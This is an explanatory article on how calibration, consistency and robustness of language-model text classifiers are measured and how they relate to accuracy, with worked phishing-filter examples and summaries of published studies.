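# Calibration, consistency and robustness of language-model classifiers, and how they relate to accuracy

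## What does accuracy leave out when a language model classifies text?

Text classification means giving each piece of text one label from a fixed set. For example, a mail filter labels messages as phishing or safe, and a moderation system labels comments as abusive or acceptable. Many organisations now use a large language model (LLM) for this. An LLM is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and it can follow written instructions. An LLM used to classify text, whether through a prompt or after extra training, is called an LLM classifier.

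Researchers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of texts it labels correctly. Two classifiers with the same accuracy can still differ in how closely their confidence matches how often they are right (calibration), how often they give a text the same label again (consistency), and how much accuracy they keep when someone rewords the text (robustness). Some researchers hold that these properties vary independently of accuracy, others that they mostly vary with it. They disagree partly because "independently" has at least four meanings here.

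### How a language model assigns a label

In zero-shot classification, the prompt contains only the text to classify and a description of the labels. Few-shot classification adds a few labelled examples to the prompt. In fine-tuning, a developer changes the model itself by continuing its training on labelled texts.

A study of phishing detection includes all of these. In *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Ganiuly and Smaiyl (2025) ran OpenAI's GPT-4 zero-shot, gave Meta's LLaMA-3-8B three example emails, and fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base, a much smaller model that outputs a score for each label instead of writing a reply. Studies often include such models as a baseline, though few people would call DeBERTa large. Both prompted models received the same template, which set out the task and the reply format, and each returned a label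 with a confidence score. A script tried to repair any malformed reply or queried the model once more.

Results depend a good deal on how a model is prompted and whether it is fine-tuned. On a news-classification task, *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 score (from 0 to 1, higher is better) of 0.907 with no examples, 0.635 with two and 0.785 with five. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did very badly with no examples but recovered with one. Larger models are also not always better. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), zero-shot LLMs matched or beat a fine-tuned model on sentiment, but fine-tuned models beat most LLMs on genre and topic. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) finds that fine-tuned models are competitive with LLMs and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost.

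An accuracy figure describes a model together with its prompt or training, as does every other measurement of a classifier. Ganiuly and Smaiyl's three systems differ in both, so it is hard to tell whether a gap between them comes from the model or from how it was prompted or trained.

### Where the confidence comes from

Confidence is the probability a classifier assigns to its own answer. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) distinguishes three sources for it.

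An LLM generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the model answers "phishing", the probability of that token can serve as the confidence. The model has already computed this number, which can take almost any value between 0 and 1, but some commercial providers do not share it with customers. *CLSGen* (2026) adds that the number is sensitive to how the model splits text into tokens and does not reflect all of the model's reasoning.

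The second source is a confidence score from 0 to 100 that the user requests in the prompt, which works with any model. In the version that *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) describes, the prompt contains the text and one candidate label, the model outputs a number for how likely that label is to be correct, and the researchers average the number over several runs.

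The confidence scores that models state tend to be too high, and they take few distinct values. Merdjanovska and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences. The model stated only eight different scores, and more than half of its answers had a score of exactly 95%. This is a problem for anyone who wants to accept confident answers and send the rest to a person. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers left an accuracy of 97.9% on the others. Reaching 98% meant rejecting 39.7%, because there was no score between those two cutoffs. When the researchers weighted each digit of the stated score by its token probability, the eight values became at least 630, and rejecting 28.1% of answers was enough to reach 98%.

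The third source of confidence scores is repeated sampling. The user runs the same prompt several times, with the model's randomness turned up, and uses the share of replies that agree as the confidence. With four samples and two labels, the winning label can only score 50%, 75% or 100%, and the user pays for four replies. This kind of confidence is also itself a measure of consistency, so the classifier's calibration and consistency overlap.

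How well calibrated a model looks depends on how its confidence is obtained. Across four datasets, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that the average gap between Qwen3-32B's confidence and its accuracy was 23.5 percentage points when the model stated its confidence as a number, 28.3 when confidence came from token probabilities and 29.6 when it came from sampling. This order may not be stable. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that whether stated or token confidence looks better can depend on how the comparison is set up, even when the answers are the same.

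### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Suppose a company tests a classifier on 100 emails, of which 20 are phishing and 80 are safe.

| | Labelled phishing | Labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| Really phishing | 17 | 3 |
| Really safe | 2 | 78 |

The classifier is right on 17 + 78 = 95 emails, so its accuracy is 95%. Precision is the share of its phishing alarms that are genuine: 17 of 19, or 89%. Recall is the share of the phishing emails that it catches: 17 of 20, or 85%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which sits closer to the lower figure:

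F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.87

The extra measures are useful when one label is rare. A filter that labels every email safe would have 80% accuracy on this test but zero recall, because it would catch no phishing. When the classes are more even and the two kinds of error are about equally common, accuracy and F1 are close. In Ganiuly and Smaiyl's results, they differ by less than one percentage point for every model (GPT-4, for example, has an accuracy of 0.966 and an F1 of 0.961).

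All four measures count right and wrong labels from a single run on one wording of each email. None of them uses the model's confidence in its labels.

### Two classifiers, each right on 95 emails

Two invented classifiers, A and B, both produce the table above, so their accuracy, precision, recall and F1 are identical. The company then looks at their confidence, runs the test a second time, and runs it again on reworded emails.

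| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Emails right, first run | 95 | 95 |
| Higher-confidence answers | 90 at 98%, of which 88 right | 60 at 99%, of which 57 right |
| Lower-confidence answers | 10 at 70%, of which 7 right | 40 at 60%, of which 38 right |
| Labels that change on a second run | 0 | 8 |
| Emails right after rewording | 81 | 93 |

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. When classifier A is 70% confident, it is right 70% of the time, and when it is 98% confident, it is right almost exactly 98% of the time. Classifier B is right 95% of the time whether its confidence is 99% or 60%, so its confidence doesn't help the company find mistakes. A person who checks the ten emails where A had low confidence finds three of its five mistakes. Checking B's low-confidence answers would mean reading forty emails to find two mistakes.

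That last difference is partly in discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A classifier can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly. If it assigned 95% confidence to its answer for every email and was right on 95% of them, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores would not help a reader find the mistakes.

Consistency is how well a classifier's labels agree across repeated runs or rewordings. For example, classifiers A and B each label 100 texts twice, and both are 95% accurate on the first run. On the second run, A returns the same labels, including the same five mistakes. B changes eight labels, correcting four errors and making four new ones, so its accuracy is still 95%. Comparing the two sets of labels measures consistency without requiring the correct answers.

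Robustness is how well a classifier keeps its accuracy when the text changes in a way that shouldn't affect the correct label, such as a typo or a paraphrase. Measuring it requires the correct labels. For example, a phishing email is still phishing when "Verify your account" becomes "confirm your login details", but paraphrases like this reduce classifier A's accuracy from 95% to 81% and classifier B's only to 93%.

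Neither classifier is better on every measure. A company that wants one overall score has to decide how to weight calibration against robustness, and that decision can determine which classifier scores higher.

Researchers use these terms differently. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, make much the same division but group calibration and discrimination as "predictability". Ganiuly and Smaiyl use "robustness" for the share of emails that keep their label after paraphrasing. That calculation doesn't use correct answers, so by the definitions above it measures consistency.

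### HELM and the idea of measuring side by side

The practice of reporting such properties alongside accuracy for many language models at once comes largely from a Stanford project. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, or HELM (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), tested 30 models on 16 core tasks, including sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and other text classification. It measured accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency, covering 98 of the 112 combinations of task and measure. Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9% of the core tasks, so even comparisons of accuracy were incomplete.

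Their working definitions are close to the ones above. If a calibrated model gives each of 1,000 sentences a 0.7 probability of being toxic, about 700 should be toxic. To measure robustness, they made mild changes to each text, such as misspellings and altered capitals, and counted the model's worst result across the versions. Consistency was not among the seven measures. The researchers ran everything three times with different examples in the prompt, but they used the spread in results to judge how noisy those results were, not to score models.

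*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) found that accuracy and robustness were strongly correlated across models, and attributed this partly to how it measured robustness. The relationship between calibration and accuracy varied by task. A year later, *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), a smaller version of the benchmark, dropped robustness because it had tracked accuracy so closely, and calibration because many newer models no longer exposed their probabilities.

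HELM's finding on robustness is hard to reconcile with Ganiuly and Smaiyl's conclusion, three years later, that "reliability varies independently of raw accuracy". HELM's original results cover models from 2022 and earlier, and its leaderboards have taken no new evaluations since June 1, 2026, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*.

### Four meanings of "independent of accuracy"

The two statements need not conflict, because someone who calls a property independent of accuracy may be making any of these claims:

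1. Two models of equal accuracy can differ in the property.
2. Across many models, the property is uncorrelated with accuracy.
3. Ranking models by the property gives a different order from ranking them by accuracy.
4. A developer can change the property without changing accuracy.

The claim about equal accuracy is the easiest to establish, because one real pair like A and B is enough if the difference is larger than chance would produce. The claim about correlation is much stronger. It covers a whole population of models, so testing it takes many models rather than a few striking pairs.

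Classifiers with the same accuracy can differ in calibration even when more accurate classifiers are generally better calibrated. In an invented example with six classifiers, two have an accuracy of 80%, two 90% and two 95%. The average gap between confidence and hit rate is 15 and 12 points for the 80% pair, 9 and 6 points for the 90% pair, and 7 and 3 points for the 95% pair. Across all six, the correlation between accuracy and this gap is about −0.90, which means that higher accuracy tends to go with a smaller gap.

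Among the six classifiers, one with 90% accuracy has a gap of 6 points, which is better than the 7-point gap of one with 95% accuracy. The ranking by gap can therefore differ from the ranking by accuracy even when the two measures are strongly correlated, though a one-point difference may just be noise.

Developers can change a classifier's calibration or consistency without changing its accuracy, and for calibration this is routine. In temperature scaling, a developer divides the model's raw label scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities. The highest score stays the highest, so the labels and accuracy stay the same, but every confidence value can change. Ganiuly and Smaiyl did this to all three of their models. Consistency can be even easier to fix. A mail system that stores its first label for each email and returns it on every later request is perfectly consistent,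 with the same accuracy as before. Neither method shows whether more accurate models tend to be better calibrated or more consistent before such adjustments.

Models of equal accuracy can differ in calibration, consistency or robustness, and developers can adjust one of these properties on its own, even when it is strongly correlated with accuracy across models. Someone choosing between two classifiers that are both right 95% of the time therefore has to measure these properties directly. The correlation matters more when deciding whether to drop a measure from a benchmark, as the HELM team did with robustness.

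In Ganiuly and Smaiyl's results, GPT-4 ranks first, LLaMA-3-8B second and DeBERTa third on accuracy and on each of their measures of calibration, consistency and robustness. This makes it hard to argue that these properties are independent of accuracy in the sense of ranking models differently, and three models are far too few to show that they are uncorrelated with it.

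## How is calibration measured?

Researchers most often measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between how confident a classifier is and how often it is right. Other measures weight the gaps differently or combine calibration with accuracy, so different measures can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders.

### Expected calibration error

To compute ECE, a researcher sorts the classifier's answers into bins of similar confidence, such as 0.9 to 1.0. Each bin has a mean confidence and a hit rate, the share of its answers that are right. ECE is the average difference between the two, ignoring the sign and giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

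ECE = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |hit rate − mean confidence|

Suppose a classifier labels 100 texts and has only two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Hit rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05. The classifier is overconfident in the first row and underconfident in the second, so the two errors mostly cancel in the overall averages. Mean confidence is 0.85 and accuracy is 0.84, a gap of only 0.01.

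Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used ECE as their main measure in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, alongside reliability diagrams, which plot each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A perfectly calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Unlike ECE, the diagram shows where a classifier is overconfident, but it doesn't show how many answers are in each bin.

### Root-mean-square error and the Brier score

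Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error uses the same bins, but squares each gap before averaging and then takes the square root. In the example it is also 0.05, because the two gaps are equal. If the classifier had given confidences of 0.91 and 0.64 with the same hit rates, the gaps would be 0.01 and 0.11. ECE would still be 0.05, but RMS error would be 0.07, because squaring gives large gaps more weight. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) uses squared gaps because very badly calibrated predictions tend to do more harm. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin.

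The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 0.95 adds only 0.0025 to the total, while a wrong one adds 0.9025. For the 100 answers above:

Brier score = (54 × 0.0025 + 6 × 0.9025 + 30 × 0.09 + 10 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.1315

Lower is better, but most of this number has nothing to do with calibration. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, split the Brier score into two terms. The calibration term is the average squared gap, or RMS error squared. The refinement term is the average of hit rate × (1 − hit rate). In the example they are:

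- calibration: 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.0025
- refinement: 0.6 × 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.129

They add up to 0.1315, and refinement makes up 98% of it.

Refinement depends heavily on accuracy. If a classifier has the same hit rate at every level of confidence, its refinement term is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is 0.134 at 84% accuracy and 0.048 at 95%. The term is smaller when hit rates differ between bins, but in the example it falls only from 0.134 to 0.129.

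A more accurate classifier can therefore have a better Brier score despite much worse calibration. Suppose one classifier is right on 84% of texts and always has a confidence of 0.84. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.134. Another is right on 95% of texts but always has a confidence of 0.80, so its ECE is 0.15, yet its Brier score is better, at 0.07. Ren and colleagues conclude that the Brier score is suitable for comparing ways of calibrating one model, but misleading for comparing the calibration of different models, where it mostly follows accuracy.

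Papers also define the Brier score differently. Ren and colleagues average the squared errors over all possible labels, while *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) sums them. With two labels, the average equals the score calculated above and the sum is twice as large.

### Discrimination

ECE does not measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, give the example of a model that is right half the time. If its confidence is always 0.5, its ECE is zero. If its confidence is 0.75 for every right answer and 0.25 for every wrong one, its ECE is 0.25, even though a user could accept all the right answers and none of the wrong ones by keeping only those with confidence above 0.5.

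The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The classifier in the table has 84 right answers and 16 wrong ones, which makes 1,344 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 540 pairs (54 right answers at 0.95, each paired with 10 wrong ones at 0.70). Another 624 pairs are ties, which each count as half. AUROC is therefore (540 + 312) / 1,344 = 0.63, so this classifier's confidence is only a modest guide to its mistakes. Of the two mail filters that were both right on 95 emails, A has an AUROC of 0.76 and an ECE of 0.002, while B has an AUROC of exactly 0.50 and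 an ECE of 0.164.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving them all would ruin a classifier's calibration without changing its AUROC. *U-Trustworthy Models* (2024) compares a calibrated classifier that ranks cases badly with a miscalibrated one that ranks them properly, and argues that the second may be more trustworthy for making decisions. A user would want to know about both calibration and ranking, so a study that reports only ECE or only AUROC is incomplete.

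Many classification papers also use AUROC to measure how well a model's scores separate one label from another, such as phishing from safe. This second use is closer to a measure of accuracy, so it helps to check which one a paper reports.

### Errors that cancel between groups

ECE can be low because overconfidence on some texts offsets underconfidence on others in the same bin. Suppose a mail filter labels 100 emails, each with a confidence of 0.95, and 95 of the labels are right. Its ECE is zero. But only 20 of the 25 emails it labels as phishing are phishing, while all 75 it labels as safe are safe. The filter is therefore overconfident in its phishing labels, which are right 80% of the time, and underconfident in its safe labels, which are always right.

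Some researchers would catch this because they calculate ECE from the probability of one particular label instead of the confidence in whichever label the classifier chose. The filter gives 25 emails a 0.95 probability of being phishing, and 80% of them are. It gives the other 75 a probability of 0.05, and none are. The ECE is then 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.075. Both calculations are called ECE, and *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) notes that they give different values because they evaluate different problems.

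Other groups are harder to spot. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, used a separate predictor to estimate whether each of the Qwen3-8B model's answers to questions was right. For computer-security questions with a confidence of 70–80%, calibration looked good, with a mean confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% where the model had considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning before answering, and 90.6% for the rest. Mean confidence was about 76% in both groups. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size, was about 19 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the pooled answers.

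Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires confidence to match the hit rate within each of several chosen groups, which may overlap. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is underconfident about US state capitals and overconfident about academic citations. A typical method finds the group and confidence level with the largest error, replaces that confidence with the observed hit rate, and repeats until the remaining errors are small. When Fedorova and colleagues grouped answers by how the model had reasoned as well as by topic, the Brier score fell by a further 4.5–15.0% across four sets of questions.

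Local calibration avoids having to choose those groups by comparing each item with similar items. For each item, *Local Calibration* (Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2021) takes the items in the same confidence bin, gives more weight to those that a neural network represents similarly, and computes the gap between their confidence and hit rate. In an image classifier's best-calibrated bin, the overall gap was 0.0061, but the average local gap was 0.0411, nearly seven times as large.

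The local error depends heavily on the size of the neighbourhood. It equals the ordinary error when the neighbourhood includes the whole bin, and mostly reflects whether the model classified one item correctly when the neighbourhood shrinks to that item. Vashistha and Farahi (2025), in *I-Trustworthy Models*, developed a statistical test for local miscalibration and found that existing ways of correcting confidence were not enough to remove it.

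### Noise and the choice of bins

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier will almost always have an ECE above zero, because a test contains a limited number of texts. Suppose a classifier has a confidence close to 0.90 on each of 1,000 texts and is right 90% of the time in the long run. If a researcher sorts its answers into ten bins of 100, few bins will contain exactly 90 right answers. The standard deviation of a bin's accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, and the average distance between a bin's accuracy and 0.90 is about 0.8 times that, or 0.024. Since ECE ignores the sign of each gap, these chance differences do not cancel, and the classifier's ECE will be about 0.024 on average.

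Two classifiers with ECEs of 0.02 and 0.03 on such a test could therefore be equally well calibrated. The noise falls with the square root of the number of texts, so halving it takes four times as many texts.

Roelofs and colleagues measured this effect by simulating a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence values followed the pattern of a real image classifier, with 200 items per test and 15 bins. Over a million simulated tests, the measured error was consistently well above zero. They also found that the upward bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, so noise can hide the advantage of a well-calibrated classifier over a middling one. According to *Random Forest Calibration* (2025), a perfectly calibrated model can even have a higher ECE than a mediocre one when there is little data.

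Using fewer bins reduces the noise. With all 1,000 texts in one bin, the chance ECE drops to about 0.008, while with 100 bins of ten it rises to about 0.07. But wider bins let more errors cancel. Putting both rows of the earlier table into one bin would cut that classifier's ECE from 0.05 to 0.01. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that an estimate of ECE has to allow for both noise and cancellation.

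Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the size of the test, and Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive a number that minimises the bias in theory. Researchers most often use 15 bins of equal width, but Roelofs and colleagues got more accurate results from bins with equal numbers of answers.

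This can change which correction method someone chooses. Roelofs and colleagues compared three correction methods on each of ten image classifiers. Standard ECE gave the same best method as a more careful estimate for three of the ten classifiers, and their own version of ECE did so for seven. Their version uses the largest number of bins for which the hit rate never falls from one bin to the next.

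Berta and colleagues measure calibration without bins. They use part of the test data to learn a correction to the confidence values, then measure how much it improves the predictions on the rest. A classifier is calibrated if even the best possible correction would not improve its predictions. An imperfect correction removes only part of the calibration error, so this method underestimates the error on average, whereas binned ECE tends to overestimate it. They also prove that no method can be unbiased, even in a very simple setting.

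A comparison of two LLM classifiers should at least use the same texts and bins for both, and report how much the ECE varies when those texts are resampled. Resampling shows the random spread in the ECE but does not remove its upward bias, which can differ between the classifiers.

### The source of the confidence

The choice of bins matters less when a classifier states its confidence as a number. Qwen3-32B stated only eight different values on film reviews, so a researcher can treat each value as its own bin. Bins with equal numbers of answers would be impossible there, because one value covered more than half of the answers. Token probabilities take many more distinct values, so they need bins.

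Calibration error also depends on the source of the confidence values, and not only for Qwen3-32B. Subramani and colleagues tested six LLMs on multiple-choice exam questions, using a version of ECE that smooths over nearby confidence values instead of binning them. The average error was 0.17 when confidence came from the models' own token probabilities, and 0.07 when it came from a small classifier trained on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. The task was question answering, but choosing between fixed options is close to classification. Two models' ECEs are therefore hard to compare if their confidence comes from different sources.

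It also isn't obvious what the confidence should match when a model is sampled repeatedly. Suppose an LLM classifier gives the right label for a particular email on 70% of runs. A confidence of 0.7 exactly matches the model's success rate on this email, but if a single answer is scored 1 when right and 0 when wrong, the confidence is always off by 0.3 or 0.7.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call the first target capability calibration and the second response calibration. They show that the expected Brier scores for the two differ by the variance in whether the answers are right. In the email example, the Brier score is 0 for capability and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for response. In their question-answering tests, some sampled answers were wrong on questions that the model almost always got right. The two targets coincide for a classifier that gives the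 same label on every run.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which corrects a classifier's confidence without changing its labels, works on the raw label scores, called logits. It takes four steps:

1. The developer sets aside some labelled texts that the model did not train on, and records its logits for them.
2. The developer divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities. The probability of a label is e^(logit/T), divided by the sum of the same expression over all labels.
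3. The developer tries different values of T and keeps the one that gives the correct labels the highest probability overall. More exactly, it minimises the average of −log(probability of the correct label), known as cross-entropy.
4. The developer uses the same T for all new texts.

With two labels, a confidence of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the chosen label. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, which gives 4.36 to 1, or a confidence of 0.81. A temperature below 1 raises the confidence.

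| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 (no change) | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confidence of 0.95 becomes | 0.997 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| A confidence of 0.70 becomes | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Dividing by T keeps the logits in the same order, so no label changes. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that every other method that applies a linear formula to the logits can change some labels. It also shows that a developer who has the probabilities of all the labels, but no logits, can get the same result by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the new values to add up to 1.

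LLM users may know temperature (T) as a setting they choose by hand to control how random a model's replies are. Calibration uses the same formula, but the developer fits T to labelled data and applies it after the model has scored the labels.

Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on small neural networks that predate LLMs, using four sets of texts. ECE fell from 8.0% to 4.1% on one set of news articles, from 6.6% to 1.8% on film reviews labelled positive or negative, and from 6.7% to 2.6% on film reviews with five possible labels. On a second set of news articles, ECE was already low and rose from 0.85% to 0.91%, a change small enough to be noise.

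Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so it works best when a classifier is overconfident everywhere or underconfident everywhere. The classifier in the first table is overconfident at 0.95 and underconfident at 0.70. For its 100 answers, the best temperature is about 1.23, which lowers the two confidences to 0.92 and 0.67. This moves the larger group closer to its hit rate of 0.90 but the smaller group further from its hit rate of 0.75. As a result, ECE improves from 0.050 to 0.043, while RMS error worsens from 0.050 to 0.055.

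It does little to improve discrimination either. With two labels, it keeps all answers in the same order of confidence, and answers tied at 95% stay tied at the new value, so AUROC does not change. With three or more labels, the order can shift because the new confidence also depends on how the model divided the remaining probability among the other labels.

The method can also go wrong when the set of labelled texts is too small. If the classifier gets all of them right, the best fit is a temperature of zero, which would make it completely certain of every answer. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping the temperature at 1 or above, so that scaling can never make a classifier more confident than it was.

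*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) also recommends temperature scaling when comparing models, because general over- or underconfidence can hide other differences in their calibration. A comparison made after scaling doesn't measure how well calibrated the models are as released, so it may rank them differently from a comparison made before scaling.

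## How are consistency and robustness measured?

Unlike robustness, consistency can be measured without the correct labels, so a classifier can be perfectly consistent and still wrong every time. *Assessing Hidden Risks of LLMs* (Ye, Ou and colleagues, 2023) reports question-answering tests on several models. On one set of questions, the small model OPT-1.3B got every answer wrong, and deleting words from its input changed none of its answers.

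Other researchers besides Ganiuly and Smaiyl also use terms that differ from the ones here. Ye and colleagues write "robustness" when they add typos to a text and "consistency" when they reword the prompt, though they apply the same two measures to both. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, use "sensitivity" for how much labels vary across rewordings, and "consistency" for how similarly a model treats different texts of the same class. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, use "reliability" for agreement across repeated runs. It is safer to identify a measure by its formula than by its name, and to check whether the formula uses the correct answers.

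### Agreement across repeated runs

The simplest measure of consistency is pairwise agreement, the share of texts that get the same label on two runs. Classifier B, the mail filter that changed eight of its 100 labels on a second run, has a pairwise agreement of 92%. With more than two runs, the researcher averages the agreement over all pairs of runs.

A stricter measure is the share of texts that get the same label on every run. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, call this the total agreement rate. They calculate it once for the exact wording of the replies and once for the answers that a script extracts from them, since "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" give the same answer in different words. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) instead reports the share of texts that get more than one label in ten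 runs.

Total agreement, the share of texts that get the same label on every run, falls as the number of runs grows. Suppose a classifier gives each text its usual label on 90% of runs and the other label on 10%. Two runs agree on 82% of texts (0.9² + 0.1²), three runs on 73% and ten runs on only 35%. In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), three models gave the same label on all three runs for 81.1% to 89.1% of items. Their total agreement over ten runs would probably be much lower. Pairwise agreement is the same on average however many runs there are.

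Some agreement happens by chance, especially when one label is common. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated runs would match if they used each label as often as the real runs do. If both runs label half of the emails as phishing, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and an observed agreement of 92% gives a kappa of 0.84. If both runs label only 5% as phishing, chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, and the same 92% gives a kappa of 0.16.

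The low kappa reflects a real problem. Out of 100 emails, each run flags five as phishing, but only one email is flagged in both runs. But kappa alone can also mislead. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* used a similar statistic, which was lower for the kinds of text where one label dominated, even though raw agreement was highest there. Reporting both kappa and raw agreement therefore makes sense.

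### Stable scores, changing labels

Some researchers instead report how much F1 or accuracy varies between runs. This can miss many changes in individual labels, as it would for classifier B, whose accuracy was the same on both runs. Suppose 20 of 100 emails are phishing, and on each of two runs a classifier catches 15 of them and raises five false alarms. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75 both times, so the variance of F1 is zero. But if the second run misses five different phishing emails and raises its false alarms on five different safe ones, 20 of the 100 labels have changed.

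Atil and colleagues found changes on this scale when they ran five LLMs ten times each on multiple-choice questions, a task close to classification. They calculated a best possible accuracy, which counts a question as right if any run got it right, and a worst possible accuracy, which requires all ten runs to be right. For GPT-4o on college mathematics, with example questions in the prompt, these were 88% and 44%, so the model was right on some runs and wrong on others for 44% of the questions. It switched between wrong answers on another 6% and gave the same answer every time on the remaining 50%. Across all their tests, the accuracy of whole runs differed by at most 15 percentage points.

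### Outcome consistency

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. They ran each task five times and calculated its outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. They averaged the scores over all tasks.

The formula comes from the variance of an outcome that is 1 for success and 0 for failure. That variance is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. Dividing by 0.25 gives 4p(1 − p), which runs from 0 to 1, and subtracting this from 1 gives (2p − 1)².

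| Successful runs out of five | p | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.04 |

If a classifier with two labels gives the right label with probability p, the chance that two runs agree is p² + (1 − p)². Outcome consistency is twice this chance minus 1. For an email that gets the right label on four of five runs (p = 0.8), two runs agree 68% of the time, so outcome consistency is 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36, which looks worse than it is. A paper that reports outcome consistency will therefore show lower numbers than one that reports pairwise agreement, even if the classifiers behave identically.

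Unlike pairwise agreement, outcome consistency can be computed only when the correct answers are known, because it compares successes and failures instead of labels. With two labels, comparing outcomes is equivalent to comparing labels, since any two wrong answers for a text must be the same label. With three or more, a classifier could give a text different wrong labels on different runs and still get a perfect score, because p would be 0.

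The score is also too high when there are few runs. If a classifier's label for an email is effectively a coin toss, p is 0.5 in the long run and outcome consistency should be 0. But five runs cannot split evenly, and the average score is 0.2. The excess is 4p(1 − p) divided by the number of runs, so a fair comparison between two studies needs the same number of runs in each. The 2026 version of the agent study also corrects an error in an earlier preprint's calculation of this measure, so figures from the two versions may not match.

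### Why labels change at temperature zero

Some variation between runs is deliberate. At a temperature of 1, an LLM picks each token at random according to its probability, so if "phishing" has a probability of 70%, the email will get a different label on about three runs in ten. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same label, but in practice the label often still varies.

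The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

A provider's server processes requests from several customers together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the software adds numbers. The same email can therefore get slightly different token probabilities at noon and at midnight. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the same prompt can produce different text depending on whether the server processes it alone or in a batch.

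These differences are tiny, so they change a label only when two labels are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with single words. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the model wrote a different reply. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation is significant for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but negligible near 0 or 1. Borderline emails are therefore much more likely to change label than clear ones.

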